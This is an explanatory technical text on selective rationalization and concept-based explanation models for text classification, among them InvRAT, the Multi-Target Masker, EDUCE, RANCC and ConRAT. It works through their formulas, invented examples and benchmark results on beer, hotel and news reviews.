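A rationale can have high precision and still miss relevant words. People marked about 18% of the words as relevant to appearance, according to *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019). A model that selects 14% of the words with 96.3% precision therefore covers roughly three quarters of the marked text. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer complains of a cloudy, washed-out yellow beer that looks "pretty gross", with no head and no lacing (the foam that clings to the glass). Lei and colleagues' model selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". Those words were enough to predict a negative rating, but they leave out the clearest complaint, "pretty gross".

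Yu and colleagues add a third network, the *complement predictor*, which tries to predict the label from the words the generator did not select. If it succeeds, the generator has left something useful behind. With $L_p$ for the predictor's error and $L_c$ for the complement predictor's error, the generator pays an extra penalty:

$$L_g=\max\{L_p-L_c+h,\;0\}$$

The penalty is zero once the unselected words predict the label worse than the rationale does by at least the margin $h$. It counteracts the length penalty, since the generator must select all the strong evidence within its word limit. It also discourages the generator from signalling the label through arbitrary words, such as a comma for "negative", because the real evidence would then remain among the unselected words.

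A second change helps the prediction. An ordinary classifier first reads the whole review and passes its predicted label to the generator, which then looks for words that justify it. Yu and colleagues call this generator *introspective*. They tested all combinations on appearance, with ratings converted to positive or negative:

| Model | Accuracy with 10% of words | Precision with 10% | Recall with 20% |
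|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 82.1% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| With complement predictor | 83.5% | 86.5% | 85.2% |
| Introspective generator | 87.1% | 68.4% | 59.6% |
| Introspective, with complement predictor | 86.2% | 85.7% | 79.4% |

A classifier that read the full text was right 87.6% of the time. The introspective generator was nearly as accurate, but on its own it chose much worse words. Adding the complement predictor mostly fixed this, though the unselected words still contained some evidence. In a harder test on the appearance sentences alone, a classifier that saw only the full model's unselected words was right 73.6% of the time, only slightly less than the 74.6% it reached with the original model's unselected words. People shown the unselected words guessed the rating correctly 58.0% of the time with the full model, compared with 63.5% with the original.

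In the same paper, Yu and colleagues rebuilt the original model and found that, with 10% of words selected, its precision was 90.1% when trained on numerical ratings and 86.1% when trained on positive and negative labels. They take this as a sign that finer labels give more guidance.

The models so far look for the evidence behind one label. But a reviewer who dislikes the aroma may still mention a pleasant hint of citrus. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposes CAR, a model that trains six networks to find the evidence on both sides. For the positive class, one generator selects support for "positive" in positive reviews. A second does the same in negative reviews, selecting whatever praise they contain. A discriminator receives a selection and predicts which generator produced it. The second generator learns to fool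 the discriminator, and the first learns to help it. Three more networks do the same for the negative class. CAR then lists the pros and cons of a single aspect, but it still needs labels for that aspect.

### When another aspect predicts the label just as well

When aspects are correlated, a complement predictor can make the generator more likely to select the wrong passages. If the taste passage also predicts the aroma rating, the complement predictor can use it whenever it is left out of the rationale, so training pushes the generator to include it. InvRAT, the model in *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), aims to exclude such passages. It assumes that a passage about the smell should have the same relation to the aroma rating in any group of reviews, while the relation for other passages should vary between groups.

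They illustrate this with three binary clues: what the review says about the smell, its overall verdict, and what it says about the palate. In the first group of beers, half smell good, and each clue agrees with the aroma rating 90% of the time, so the clues can't be told apart by accuracy. In the second group, 60% smell good, and only the smell clue keeps the same relationship to the aroma rating. A favorable smell passage still means a 90% chance of a positive aroma rating, but a favorable verdict now means a 92.6% chance and a favorable palate passage 91.2%.

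Formally, the label $Y$ must be independent of the group, or *environment*, $E$ once the rationale $Z$ is known, written $Y\perp E\mid Z$. InvRAT enforces this with two predictors. Both read the rationale, but only one also knows which environment the review comes from. The generator minimizes

$$L_i+\lambda\,h(L_i-L_e)$$

where $L_i$ is the error of the predictor without that knowledge, $L_e$ is the error of the predictor with it, and $h$ is an increasing function. If knowing the environment improves the prediction, the selected words mean different things in different environments, and the generator pays for having selected them.

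For beer reviews, Chang and colleagues built the environments from the correlations. They fitted a regression much like that of Lei and colleagues, without the overall rating, but trained on the reviews it predicted *best*. They took 5,000 reviews from the quarter with the smallest errors for one environment and 5,000 from the next quarter for the other. The table shows F1 against the annotations when each model selects one run of 20 words.

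| Model | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 12.3 | 34.3 | 21.6 |
| With complement predictor | 14.5 | 35.8 | 22.6 |
| InvRAT | 53.5 | 42.6 | 48.0 |

The original model's precision on appearance was 13.5%, compared with 96.3% in 2016. Randomly chosen words would do about as well or slightly better, since people marked roughly 18% of the text. Besides the difference in correlation, the later experiment used about a tenth as many reviews, binary labels, and a rule that the words must form one block. Still, InvRAT found most of the right passages when trained under the same conditions.

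Prediction accuracy did not reveal the problem. InvRAT was right about appearance in 81.3% of validation reviews and the model with a complement predictor in 82.6%, so a researcher who had only the labels would have chosen the second model, even though its rationales were mostly about something other than appearance.

InvRAT's advantage is uneven. With ten words per review, its F1 for aroma was 32.4, and the complement predictor's was 32.6. With thirty words, its F1 for palate fell to 33.9. InvRAT also needs more information than a single aspect rating, because the environments came from ratings for the other aspects. Chang and colleagues suggest using the brand of beer instead, because some brands look better and others feel better in the mouth. InvRAT did succeed with a different kind of misleading clue, punctuation that Chang and colleagues inserted into film reviews. The punctuation correlated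 with the label, more strongly in some environments than in others. The original model selected it in 78% of test reviews, and InvRAT never did.

### One model for all the aspects

When a separate model is trained for each of four aspects of a beer review, all four can select the same sentence. The Multi-Target Masker of Antognini and colleagues handles all aspects in one model, where selecting a word for one aspect makes it less likely to be selected for another. The model is trained once on the ratings for all aspects, using the full data rather than subsets chosen to reduce the correlation between those ratings.

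A recurrent network reads the review and gives every word $\ell$ a probability $m_{\ell i}$ for each of the $T$ aspects, plus a probability $m_{\ell 0}$ that the word is irrelevant. These probabilities sum to 1 for each word, whereas ordinary attention weights sum to 1 over the whole text, so raising one word's weight lowers the others'. In a hotel review that calls the room large, clean and close to the beach, the word "room" bears on three aspects, and the model can divide the word's probability among them. Training uses the Gumbel-Softmax method, with a fairly low temperature so that most words belong to only one or two aspects.

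To predict the aroma rating, the model multiplies each word's vector by the word's probability for aroma. A convolutional network then detects patterns in runs of three, five or seven words and condenses the weighted text into one vector. All aspects share this network, but each has its own small classifier. The rationale shown for aroma consists of the words for which aroma is the most probable option. The prediction, however, uses every word's probability for aroma, so a word with 0.6 for taste and 0.3 for aroma influences the aroma rating without appearing in its rationale.

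The ratings alone led to masks that made little sense, so Antognini and colleagues added two regularizers. The first controls how much text the model selects for all aspects combined:

$$p_{sel}=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(1-m_{\ell 0}),\qquad \ell_{sel}=-\lambda_p\log p_{sel}-(1-\lambda_p)\log(1-p_{sel})$$

$L$ is the number of words. The loss is smallest when the average probability of being relevant, $p_{sel}$, equals the target $\lambda_p$, which was 0.15 for beer and 0.10 for hotels. The second regularizer discourages changes of aspect from one word to the next:

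$$p_{dis}=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\|m_\ell-m_{\ell-1}\|_1}{T+1},\qquad \ell_{cont}=-\log(1-p_{dis})$$

With four aspects, going from a word that is certainly about aroma to one that is certainly about taste adds 2/5 to the sum, while staying with aroma adds nothing. The total loss is the prediction error for all aspects plus small multiples of $\ell_{sel}$ and $\ell_{cont}$. In the review that starts at an all-day birthday party, an attention model without these terms switched aspects 56 times, but the Multi-Target Masker switched three times.

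On the annotated beer reviews, its precision was 96.7% for appearance, 96.6% for smell and 81.7% for palate, with 14%, 7% and 7% of the words selected. These scores average 1.1 points above the 2016 scores of Lei and colleagues, which Antognini and colleagues copied into their table. The 2016 scores come from decorrelated subsets, and according to a footnote, the older models did significantly worse on the original data. The new model used the harder data, but it also had far more reviews and all the ratings at once, so the one-point gap is weak evidence of which design is better.

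A comparison of typical words is more informative because it includes the older model trained on both versions of the data. Antognini and colleagues listed the ten most characteristic words that each model selected for an aspect. When the older model was trained on decorrelated reviews, its list for appearance began with "head", "color", "white" and "brown". When it was trained on the full data, the list began with "nothing", "beautiful", "lager" and "nice". For taste, the model trained on the full data selected words such as "decent", "great", "complex" and "delicious". Even with a label for taste, it tended to select general praise, much as one would expect from a model with only an overall label. The Multi-Target Masker's words for taste were "malt", "sweet", "hops" and "flavor".

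The hotel reviews have no annotated sentences, so the evidence about their rationales is indirect. A measure of how often an aspect's typical words occur in the same texts averaged 0.432 for the Multi-Target Masker and 0.165 for the older model. Two people also looked for words that didn't fit their aspect, such as "dirty" under value for money. They found about 1.9 times as many such words in the other models' lists as in the Multi-Target Masker's. But a coherent list of words doesn't show that the model picked the right passage in a given review.

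The other half of the evaluation measures how well the models predict whether each aspect rating is positive. The scores are macro F1, an average that gives rare classes or aspects the same weight as common ones.

| Model | Beer | Hotels | Decorrelated beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no explanation | 76.5 | 90.3 | 78.2 |
| Lei and colleagues, one model per aspect | 76.6 | 87.5 | 77.1 |
| Separate attention for each aspect | 78.5 | 90.2 | 79.0 |
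| Multi-Target Masker | 78.6 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| Plain network with the masks as extra input | 78.9 | 90.8 | 79.7 |

Antognini and colleagues conclude that their kind of interpretability does not reduce accuracy. The beer results in the table support this, but on hotel reviews the Multi-Target Masker did slightly worse than the plain network, and only the variant in the last row did better. That variant reads the entire review with the masks attached to the word vectors, so its prediction can also depend on words that aren't highlighted.

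They also attribute the older model's low scores to correlated ratings. But it trailed the best variant by 2.3 points on the full beer data and 2.6 points on the decorrelated data. If correlation were the main cause, the gap should have shrunk. These scores are weaker evidence that correlation harms prediction than the word lists are that it harms the choice of rationales.

### Results from 2025

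Recent papers still start from the generator and predictor of 2016. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* compares several designs on the aroma aspect of the beer reviews. They include FR, in which the generator and the predictor share one encoder, and G-RAT, which uses an extra module to guide the selection. The encoders are a GRU, a type of recurrent network, with one or three layers, and BERT, a much larger network that has already learned from large amounts of general text. The scores are F1 against the annotations:

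| Model | GRU, one layer | GRU, three layers | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 41.8 | 44.9 | 32.0 |
| InvRAT | 44.1 | 45.0 | 33.2 |
| FR | 50.2 | 53.7 | 39.5 |
| G-RAT | 52.9 | 56.5 | 38.4 |

Each design did worse with BERT than with either GRU. In the InvRAT paper, InvRAT led the original model by about eight points for aroma at 20 words. In this comparison, its lead is two points with one layer and almost nothing with three. PLMR, introduced in the same paper as this comparison, adapts the framework to pretrained networks. Its reported F1 is up to 9% higher than that of earlier methods with a GRU, and up to 17% higher than that of earlier methods with pretrained models. These figures come from the most favorable comparisons, so the typical gain is smaller.

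Correlated ratings remain a problem in this work. The same paper trained a GRU classifier on appearance only and found that it could also predict the aroma and palate ratings well, so an appearance label also reflects, to a considerable extent, how the reviewer rated the rest of the beer.

*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* tries to break the link by rewriting the training reviews. For example, a review might praise both the smell and the taste and have a positive label for smell. A rationale model selects the sentence about the smell, and the method replaces it with a complaint about the smell and changes the label to negative. The new review still praises the taste, so in the enlarged data set the taste no longer predicts the smell rating. If the model selects the taste sentence by mistake, the rewritten review pairs a complaint about taste with a negative label for smell, which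 strengthens the wrong connection. After each round, the method trains a new rationale model on the enlarged data and uses it to select sentences in the next round.

It outperformed the baselines in all eight experiments, six on human-written reviews from RateBeer and TripAdvisor and two on text generated by a language model. It selects whole sentences, as the people who annotated the beer reviews did. Scores for sentence selection are therefore not comparable with those of models that select individual words or runs of ten or twenty words.

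The paper's theoretical analysis also shows that the final result depends heavily on the first round. In a simplified case, the right passage agrees with the label 90% of the time and a misleading one 85%. A selector that compares them on 35 reviews picks the wrong one about 27% of the time, and further rounds reduce this error. The argument holds only if the right passage is more informative than the misleading one and the first model's error rate is below a threshold. Above that threshold, each round makes errors more frequent, and the process settles on the wrong aspect.

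## How can a model learn which concepts are present from class labels alone?

EDUCE, the model of Bouchacourt and Denoyer, starts with a fixed number of undefined concepts, ten in most experiments, and learns what each one is while learning to predict ordinary class labels. These labels don't identify the concepts, whereas an aroma rating at least identifies the aspect a rationale model should look for. For each concept, EDUCE selects one excerpt from the text and decides whether that excerpt shows the concept to be present. It then predicts the class using only these decisions.

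### From a news story to a class

One of the paper's examples is a business story in which the government reports that retail sales have recovered from a midsummer slump. EDUCE classifies it in three steps.

First, it selects the excerpts. A recurrent network reads the story in both directions and turns each word $w_k$ into a vector $h_k$ that also reflects the surrounding words. For slot $c$, every word then gets a probability of being the first word of the excerpt:

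$$p_{start}(w_k\mid x,c)=\frac{\exp(\gamma_c\cdot h_k)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\gamma_c\cdot h_j)}$$

A second set of scores gives the probabilities for the last word, restricted to positions that make the excerpt 3 to 10 words long. If "retail" has a 60% chance of being the first word and "back" then has a 50% chance of being the last, the model selects "retail sales bounced back" 30% of the time. The model selects an excerpt separately for each slot and may select the same words for two slots.

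Next, the model averages the word vectors of each excerpt into a single vector $s_c$ and computes the probability that the concept is present, $\sigma(\alpha_c\cdot s_c)$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha_c$ is a list of weights that belongs to the slot. The presence score $z_c$ is a random draw, 1 or 0, with that probability. With three slots and invented numbers, the result could be:

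| Slot | Excerpt | $\alpha_c\cdot s_c$ | Probability of presence | $z_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "retail sales bounced back" | 2.2 | 90% | 1 |
| 2 | "the government said" | 1.4 | 80% | 1 |
| 3 | "a midsummer slump" | −1.7 | 15% | 0 |

Finally, a linear classifier adds up the weights of the concepts that are present. Suppose concept 1 adds 2.5 to Business, 0 to Science and Technology, −1.0 to World and −1.5 to Sports, while concept 2 adds 0.5, −0.5, 1.5 and −1.0 to the same classes in that order. The totals are 3.0 for Business, −0.5 for Science and Technology, 0.5 for World and −2.5 for Sports. A softmax converts these totals to a 90% probability of Business. Without concept 1, World would lead with 63% and Business would fall to 23%.

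The classifier receives only the values 1, 1 and 0, so it can't use anything else about the words "retail sales". It also has no constant term, so all four classes get the same probability if every concept is absent.

### A classifier in place of concept labels

Each slot applies the same weights $\alpha_c$ to every text, so the excerpts within a slot tend to be similar. But several slots can still detect the same thing, or one slot can cover both football and finance.

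Bouchacourt and Denoyer therefore add a *concept classifier*. It receives the averaged vector of an excerpt and predicts which slot the excerpt came from. Nobody has to annotate anything for this, because the right answer is simply the number of the slot that made the selection. For sampled excerpts and presence scores, the joint loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p_\delta(y\mid z)+\lambda\sum_{c}-z_c\log p_\theta(c\mid s_c)$$

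The first term is the error on the class label $y$. The second is the concept classifier's error, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. All parts of the model learn together, so the excerpts change to make the concept classifier's task easier.

In the retail story, suppose the concept classifier assigns "retail sales bounced back" to slot 1 with a probability of 80% and "the government said" to slot 2 with 70%. The concept loss is then $-\ln0.8-\ln0.7$, or about 0.58. If both slots had selected "the government said", the concept classifier would have received the same vector twice, so it could do no better than 50% for each slot, and the loss would be at least 1.39. Minimizing the concept loss therefore encourages the slots to select different phrases.

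Because of the factor $z_c$, only concepts marked as present count towards the concept loss. A slot can therefore lower this loss by selecting more recognisable excerpts or by marking its concept as absent more often. If $\lambda$ were very large, the model could reduce the concept loss to zero by marking every concept absent, but the concepts would then carry no information about the class.

The random choices of excerpts and presence scores block ordinary gradients. For the presence scores, EDUCE uses a straight-through estimate, which means that it predicts with the sampled 1 or 0 but computes the gradient as if it had passed on the probability. For the excerpts, it uses a policy gradient:

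$$(\mathcal{L}-b)\,\nabla_\gamma\log p_\gamma(s\mid x)$$

Here $b$ is the average loss. In the invented example, the class loss is 0.11 and the concept loss adds 0.06 when $\lambda$ is 0.1, so the total is 0.17. If the average is 0.50, the first factor is −0.33, and the update makes the model more likely to choose these excerpts again. The same factor applies to all the slots, so a useless excerpt in one slot also becomes more likely if the excerpts in the others bring the loss below average, which is one source of noise in this method.

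### Concept accuracy

Bouchacourt and Denoyer measure how distinct the learned concepts are with a test that also works for models trained without the concept loss. After training, they collect all the excerpts from the test texts in which the model marked a concept as present. They train a new classifier on some of these excerpts to predict which concept was marked, then measure its accuracy on the rest, which they call *a posteriori concept accuracy*. With ten equally common concepts, random guessing would score 10%.

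The test used two collections. AGNews contains news stories in four classes, and DBpedia contains short encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, such as companies, plants and villages. For comparison, other versions of the model were trained with a sparsity penalty in place of the concept loss. This penalty adds a fixed amount to the loss for every concept marked as present. The figures are averages over five training runs with different random numbers.

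| Training | DBpedia: concept accuracy | DBpedia: concepts per text | AGNews: concept accuracy | AGNews: concepts per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss only | 25.9% | 5.5 | 31.0% | 5.2 |
| Concept loss, $\lambda=0.01$ | 39% | 5.4 | 40% | 4.6 |
| Concept loss, $\lambda=0.1$ | 82.4% | 3.5 | 78% | 2.4 |
| Sparsity penalty of 0.1 | 44% | 3.1 | 56% | 2.2 |
| Sparsity penalty of 1 | 77% | 1.3 | 89% | 0.5 |

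At $\lambda=0.1$, the concept loss made the concepts far more distinct and lowered classification accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also halved the number of active concepts per news story, which alone could raise the score without making any concept more coherent. The sparsity penalty of 0.1 controls for this. It left slightly fewer concepts per text but scored only 44% and 56%, so the concept loss does more than switch concepts off.

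A model can score high and still classify poorly. The model in the last row had the most distinct concepts on AGNews, but it classified only 53% of the stories correctly. The stories averaged half a concept each, so at least half had none, and the classifier could only guess the class of those.

The AGNews result also varies widely between training runs. Its standard error is 6.5 points over five runs, which implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 14 points. On DBpedia the standard error is only 0.8 points.

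### Consistent excerpts without a clear meaning

High concept accuracy means that a classifier can tell the slots apart, but a person may not be able to say what any of them is about. The measure is also close to what the concept loss optimizes, so it should improve a lot if training works at all.

On AGNews, many of the concepts make sense. Bouchacourt and Denoyer interpret five of them as computing ("software services giant", "downloading music"), companies and oil, investment and finance, sports events, and government. They concede that concept 1 is less clear. Its excerpts include "illegality of downloading", "his ever-growing swimming" and "launch of a video display chip", and "video display chip" also appears under computing.

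The other four concepts, listed in an appendix, are more mixed. Concept 3 selects "the red sox ' family day at", which overlaps with "sox ' family", selected by the sports concept. Concept 9 selects "lourdes, france", "new york -" and "ap - it", the place names and agency credits that open a news report. A classifier can recognise such openings easily, and they may help to predict the class if some kinds of story come from particular places. But few readers would accept that a story is world news because it begins with a dateline.

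DBpedia is harder to interpret. These are excerpts that the paper prints for three of the ten slots:

| Slot | Examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a secondary school", "a major poet", "a type viia u-boat" |
| 5 | "is a village", "is a genus of crane fly", "was a type viia u-boat" |
| 2 | "(12 april", "(born april", "release in" |

Slots 0 and 5 both select the phrase that defines the subject of the entry, and differ mainly in that slot 5 includes the verb. Because EDUCE averages the word vectors, adding "is" or "was" moves every excerpt of slot 5 in a similar direction, and the concept classifier can use that shift. Slot 2 mostly picks out dates, brackets and fragments that end in "in". The excerpts in each slot resemble one another more in grammar and punctuation than in subject matter. The ten presence scores can still help predict the class, since they have far more possible combinations than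 there are classes.

Some slots are not distinct even in this sense. The string "bollywood film released in" appears under both concept 1 and concept 9.

Antognini and Faltings, who proposed ConRAT as an alternative, say it is unclear whether EDUCE's concepts are interpretable. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* regards all models that learn concepts without concept labels as low-trust by definition, because nobody controls what they learn. The AGNews concepts suggest that this is too sweeping, since a reader can name at least half of them. But the reader has to inspect the excerpts to find out which ones, because the concept accuracy doesn't show this.

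A later method has the same gap. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) also train a model to keep examples of the same concept similar and the averages of different concepts far apart. They say the concepts can still be semantically ambiguous after this training, so they add a stage to make them easier to understand.

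### What the class label encourages

Results on AGNews may make the method look better than it is, because the dataset's labels are themselves topics. A story about oil prices is more likely to be business news, so a concept for oil helps predict the label. Different concepts help predict sentiment labels.

Bouchacourt and Denoyer also trained EDUCE on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews with five classes from very negative to very positive. Concepts 3, 5 and 7 appeared mostly in positive sentences and concept 8 in negative ones, and the final classifier's weights followed the same pattern. The collection also includes human sentiment labels for each word, which EDUCE didn't use in training. These labels confirm that three of the ten concepts detected praise, since the excerpts for concepts 3, 5 and 7 consisted mostly of positive words, leaving aside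 neutral ones. The concept classifier could tell these three apart to some extent, with a concept accuracy of about 60% overall, but the analysis doesn't connect any of them to acting, plot or another aspect of the film.

### Beer reviews with five ratings and with one

EDUCE's best-known concepts come from a model that had more than one label per text. Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained it on 260,000 beer reviews to predict all five ratings at once: look, smell, palate, taste and overall. They then compared the excerpts in each slot with the annotated sentences, and some of the concepts matched the aspects very closely. The table shows the aspect that each slot matched best.

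| Slot | Example | Best match | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | "nice deep brown color" | appearance | 97.1% |
| 3 | "rich malt scents" | smell | 92.4% |
| 2 | "creamy mouthfeel that" | palate | 78.2% |
| 9 | "mouthfeel is wonderful" | palate | 68.4% |
| 0 | "coffee and chocolate flavors" | smell | 55.8% |
| 4 | "12 ounce bottle acquired in a trade" | appearance | 45.3% |
| 5 | "it is delicious" | taste | 28.9% |

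These figures are for the best training run, not the average. No slot had a precision above 41% for taste. Slot 0 came closest, but it mixed taste with smell, perhaps because reviewers describe both with words like "coffee" and "chocolate". Slot 5 collected general praise, and slot 4 collected bottle sizes and dates. The concept accuracy was still 92.8%, higher than on the news stories, which again shows that slots can be easy to distinguish without matching an aspect.

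Five ratings make it easier to separate the aspects because each concept has its own weight for each rating. A concept for pleasant smells should raise the smell rating more than the others, and a concept for an attractive color should raise the appearance rating. If the two slots exchanged some of their excerpts, both predictions would get worse. With only an overall rating, each concept has a single weight, so two slots with equal weights could exchange excerpts without making the prediction worse.

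The excerpts for slot 7 also suggest that a presence score in this kind of model records favorable mentions of a concept rather than all mentions. Most of the printed examples are praise, such as "good head and lacing" and "beautiful golden-amber color". That makes sense, since merely mentioning the color does little to predict the rating. A 0 could therefore mean that the reviewer disliked the beer's appearance or that the review doesn't discuss it, and the explanation doesn't distinguish the two.

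In a second experiment, EDUCE trained on one aspect rating at a time. This is closer to having one label per text, although the label still concerned a single aspect. Bouchacourt and Denoyer pooled the words selected by all the slots and measured how many fell within the sentences annotated for that aspect:

| Aspect | Precision | Share of words selected |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 81% | 4.9% |
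| Smell | 79% | 4.8% |
| Palate | 50% | 4.1% |

The supervised rationale models had higher precision than EDUCE on all three aspects while selecting more text. EDUCE also missed most of the relevant words. For appearance, people had marked 18% of the text, and EDUCE found only about a fifth of that.

In some training runs for palate, one concept picked out numbers, with excerpts such as "12 ounce bottle". Bouchacourt and Denoyer point out that this concept is consistent even though it is unrelated to how the beer feels in the mouth.

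EDUCE's slots can come to match aspects when the labels distinguish those aspects, as in the five-rating model. EDUCE can also find some of the evidence for an aspect it has a label for, as in the single-rating models. Neither experiment trained EDUCE on the overall rating alone, so the paper doesn't test whether it could separate smell from appearance using only that rating.

### One concept for each class

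*RANCC* (Babiker, Kim and Goebel, 2020) gives each class exactly one concept, so the class label also serves as the concept label. This avoids having to decide what each concept should be. The model has two concepts for film reviews, positive and negative, and four for AGNews. Each concept is a vector with as many entries as a word vector.

RANCC gives every word in a text a probability and samples a set number of words as the rationale. The words don't have to be next to each other. A recurrent network reads them and predicts the concept. If the prediction is correct, an extra loss pulls the rationale's average vector $\hat\tau$ towards the vector $c_y$ for that class:

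$$\mathcal{L}_{clusters}=1-\frac{\hat\tau\cdot c_y}{\|\hat\tau\|\,\|c_y\|}$$

The loss is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. The model skips this loss for misclassified texts so that they don't distort the clusters.

The words RANCC selects most often are easy to understand. They include "president", "government" and "war" for world news, "microsoft", "software" and "internet" for technology, and "bad", "waste" and "boring" for negative film reviews. The list for positive reviews includes "great" and "original" but also "horror", which names a genre and could reflect which films happened to get good reviews.

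Babiker and colleagues also present plots in which the rationales form separate clusters, more clearly than with two standard plotting methods. To position a rationale, they add the vector of its predicted concept to the rationale's own vector, then plot the mean and standard deviation of the entries in the sum. The clusters are weaker evidence than they appear, because the added vector differs between classes and could separate rationales even if they contained the same words.

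A simplified version of the model gives better evidence that the concept vectors carry information. It averages the word vectors of the whole text and chooses the class whose concept vector is most similar to that average, without a recurrent network or any further training. On AGNews, it classified 82.7% of stories correctly, compared with 86% for the full model with a rationale of 10% of the words. When the rationale contained 40% of the words, the simplified version scored 86.6% and the full model 87%.

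RANCC's concepts have clear names because they are the same as the classes. For a beer review labelled "positive", the model could group words of praise under its positive concept, but it would have no separate concepts for aroma and taste.

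## How does ConRAT turn one label into several excerpts?

ConRAT (concept-based rationalizer) is designed for reviews that have only an overall rating, whereas EDUCE's beer experiments used aspect ratings. In *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems*, Antognini (2022) presents it as a generalization of the Multi-Target Masker for cases where aspect ratings may not exist. Like EDUCE, ConRAT selects one excerpt per concept and decides whether that concept is present. But its final classifier takes the words of the excerpts as input, while EDUCE's receives only a 1 or a 0 for each concept.

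ConRAT can therefore mark a passage about the color as present, then predict from its words whether the reviewer liked the color. This means one concept can cover both compliments and complaints about the same aspect.

ConRAT consists of three networks. A generator places the excerpts, a selector sets the presence scores, and a predictor computes the class. (Sun and colleagues list only the generator and the selector when they summarize the model, although the predictor is its main difference from EDUCE.) An invented review can illustrate all three: "lovely tart aroma but thin watery body, bought it last week". It has twelve words if the comma counts as one, as it does in these models. In this example, ConRAT has three concepts and excerpts of three words. Antognini and Faltings used excerpts of 10 or 20 words in their main experiments on beer reviews.

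### Placing the excerpts

The generator is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. For each concept $k$, it gives every position a score and samples a starting position $t_k^*$ according to these scores. The mask for the concept then follows automatically:

$$M_{k,t}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t_k^*\le t\le \min(t_k^*+\ell-1,\,T)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad C_k=M_k\odot X$$

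Here $t$ is a position in the text $X$, $T$ is the number of words in the text, and $\ell$ is the excerpt length, which the researcher sets in advance. The minimum cuts off an excerpt that would run past the end of the text. The excerpt is $C_k$, and $\odot$ multiplies each word by its mask entry.

For each concept, the generator chooses only where the excerpt starts. In an average beer review of 184 words, that gives it 184 options. If it could pick any set of words, it would have $2^{184}$ options, or about $2\times10^{55}$.

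Chang and colleagues used the same method in InvRAT to select a single block of text. Their generator takes the starting position with the highest score, whereas ConRAT samples it with the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. In both models, training replaces the mask with a smooth version when it computes the gradient. Let $p_k(t)$ be the probability that the excerpt starts at word $t$. The smooth mask entry is the sum of the starting probabilities at that word and the $\ell-1$ words before it:

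$$\tilde M_{k,t}=\sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1}p_k(t-j)$$

Leaving aside the random noise that ConRAT adds, this sum is the probability that the excerpt covers word $t$. With invented numbers for concept 2, the middle of the review looks like this:

| | "but" | "thin" | "watery" | "body" | "," |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of starting here | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask if the excerpt starts at "thin" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
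| Smooth mask | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the prediction would improve with more weight on "body", the gradient raises the scores of the three positions where an excerpt could start and include that word: "thin", "watery" and "body" itself.

ConRAT may have done much worse without a fixed length partly because flexible lengths are hard to tune. InvRAT uses a fixed block, but Chang and colleagues also describe a flexible alternative, with one penalty for the number of words selected and another for gaps between them. They warn that balancing these penalties against the rest of the objective takes sophisticated tuning, and ConRAT would have to balance them for several masks at once.

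### Presence scores

A review may not mention every concept, but the generator always produces $K$ excerpts. In the invented review, concept 3 might get "bought it last", which has nothing to do with the beer's quality. The selector lets ConRAT ignore such an excerpt.

It first condenses the excerpt into one vector, $H_{C_k}$. EDUCE gives each word in an excerpt equal weight when it does this. ConRAT uses attention, which learns how much weight each word should get, so "aroma" could count for more than "lovely". The selector then computes

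$$\pi_k=\sigma(w\cdot H_{C_k}),\qquad s_k\sim\text{RelaxedBernoulli}(\pi_k)$$

where $w$ is a learned list of weights, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\pi_k$ is the probability that concept $k$ is present. The presence score $s_k$ is a random draw, 1 or 0, made separately for each concept. The relaxed Bernoulli distribution is the Gumbel-Softmax for a choice between two options, and it gives training a gradient for this step too. If $w\cdot H_{C_3}$ is −2, for example, "bought it last" has a 12% chance of counting as present.

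### From excerpts to a prediction

The predictor receives only the excerpts that the selector has marked as present. Another recurrent network condenses each of them into a vector $h'_{C_k}$, and a linear layer turns this vector into class scores. The model then adds up the scores of all the concepts:

$$P_k=W h'_{C_k}+b,\qquad p(y\mid C,M,X)=\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k P_k s_k\Big)$$

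$P_k$ contains one score for each class. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are learned and are the same for all concepts. Each concept has its own learned weight $\alpha_k$, and the softmax converts the totals into probabilities for the label $y$. For the invented review, the calculation could be:

| Concept | Excerpt | $s_k$ | $\alpha_k$ | Class scores (positive, negative) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
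| 1 | "lovely tart aroma" | 1 | 0.6 | (2.0, −1.0) | (1.2, −0.6) |
| 2 | "thin watery body" | 1 | 1.0 | (−0.5, 1.0) | (−0.5, 1.0) |
| 3 | "bought it last" | 0 | 0.8 | not used | (0, 0) |
| Total | | | | | (0.7, 0.4) |

The probability of "positive" is $e^{0.7}/(e^{0.7}+e^{0.4})$, or about 0.57. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the totals. The aroma adds 1.8 to that difference and the body subtracts 1.5, which leaves 0.3. A reader who doesn't mind thin beer can remove the body (concept 2), which raises the probability to 0.86.

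The presence score also appears in the final sum because the linear layer would otherwise add $b$ to the class scores even for an excerpt whose words are all blanked out. Each concept that is present therefore adds $\alpha_k b$ to the totals, whatever its words are. If all the concepts are absent, both totals are zero and the probability is 50%.

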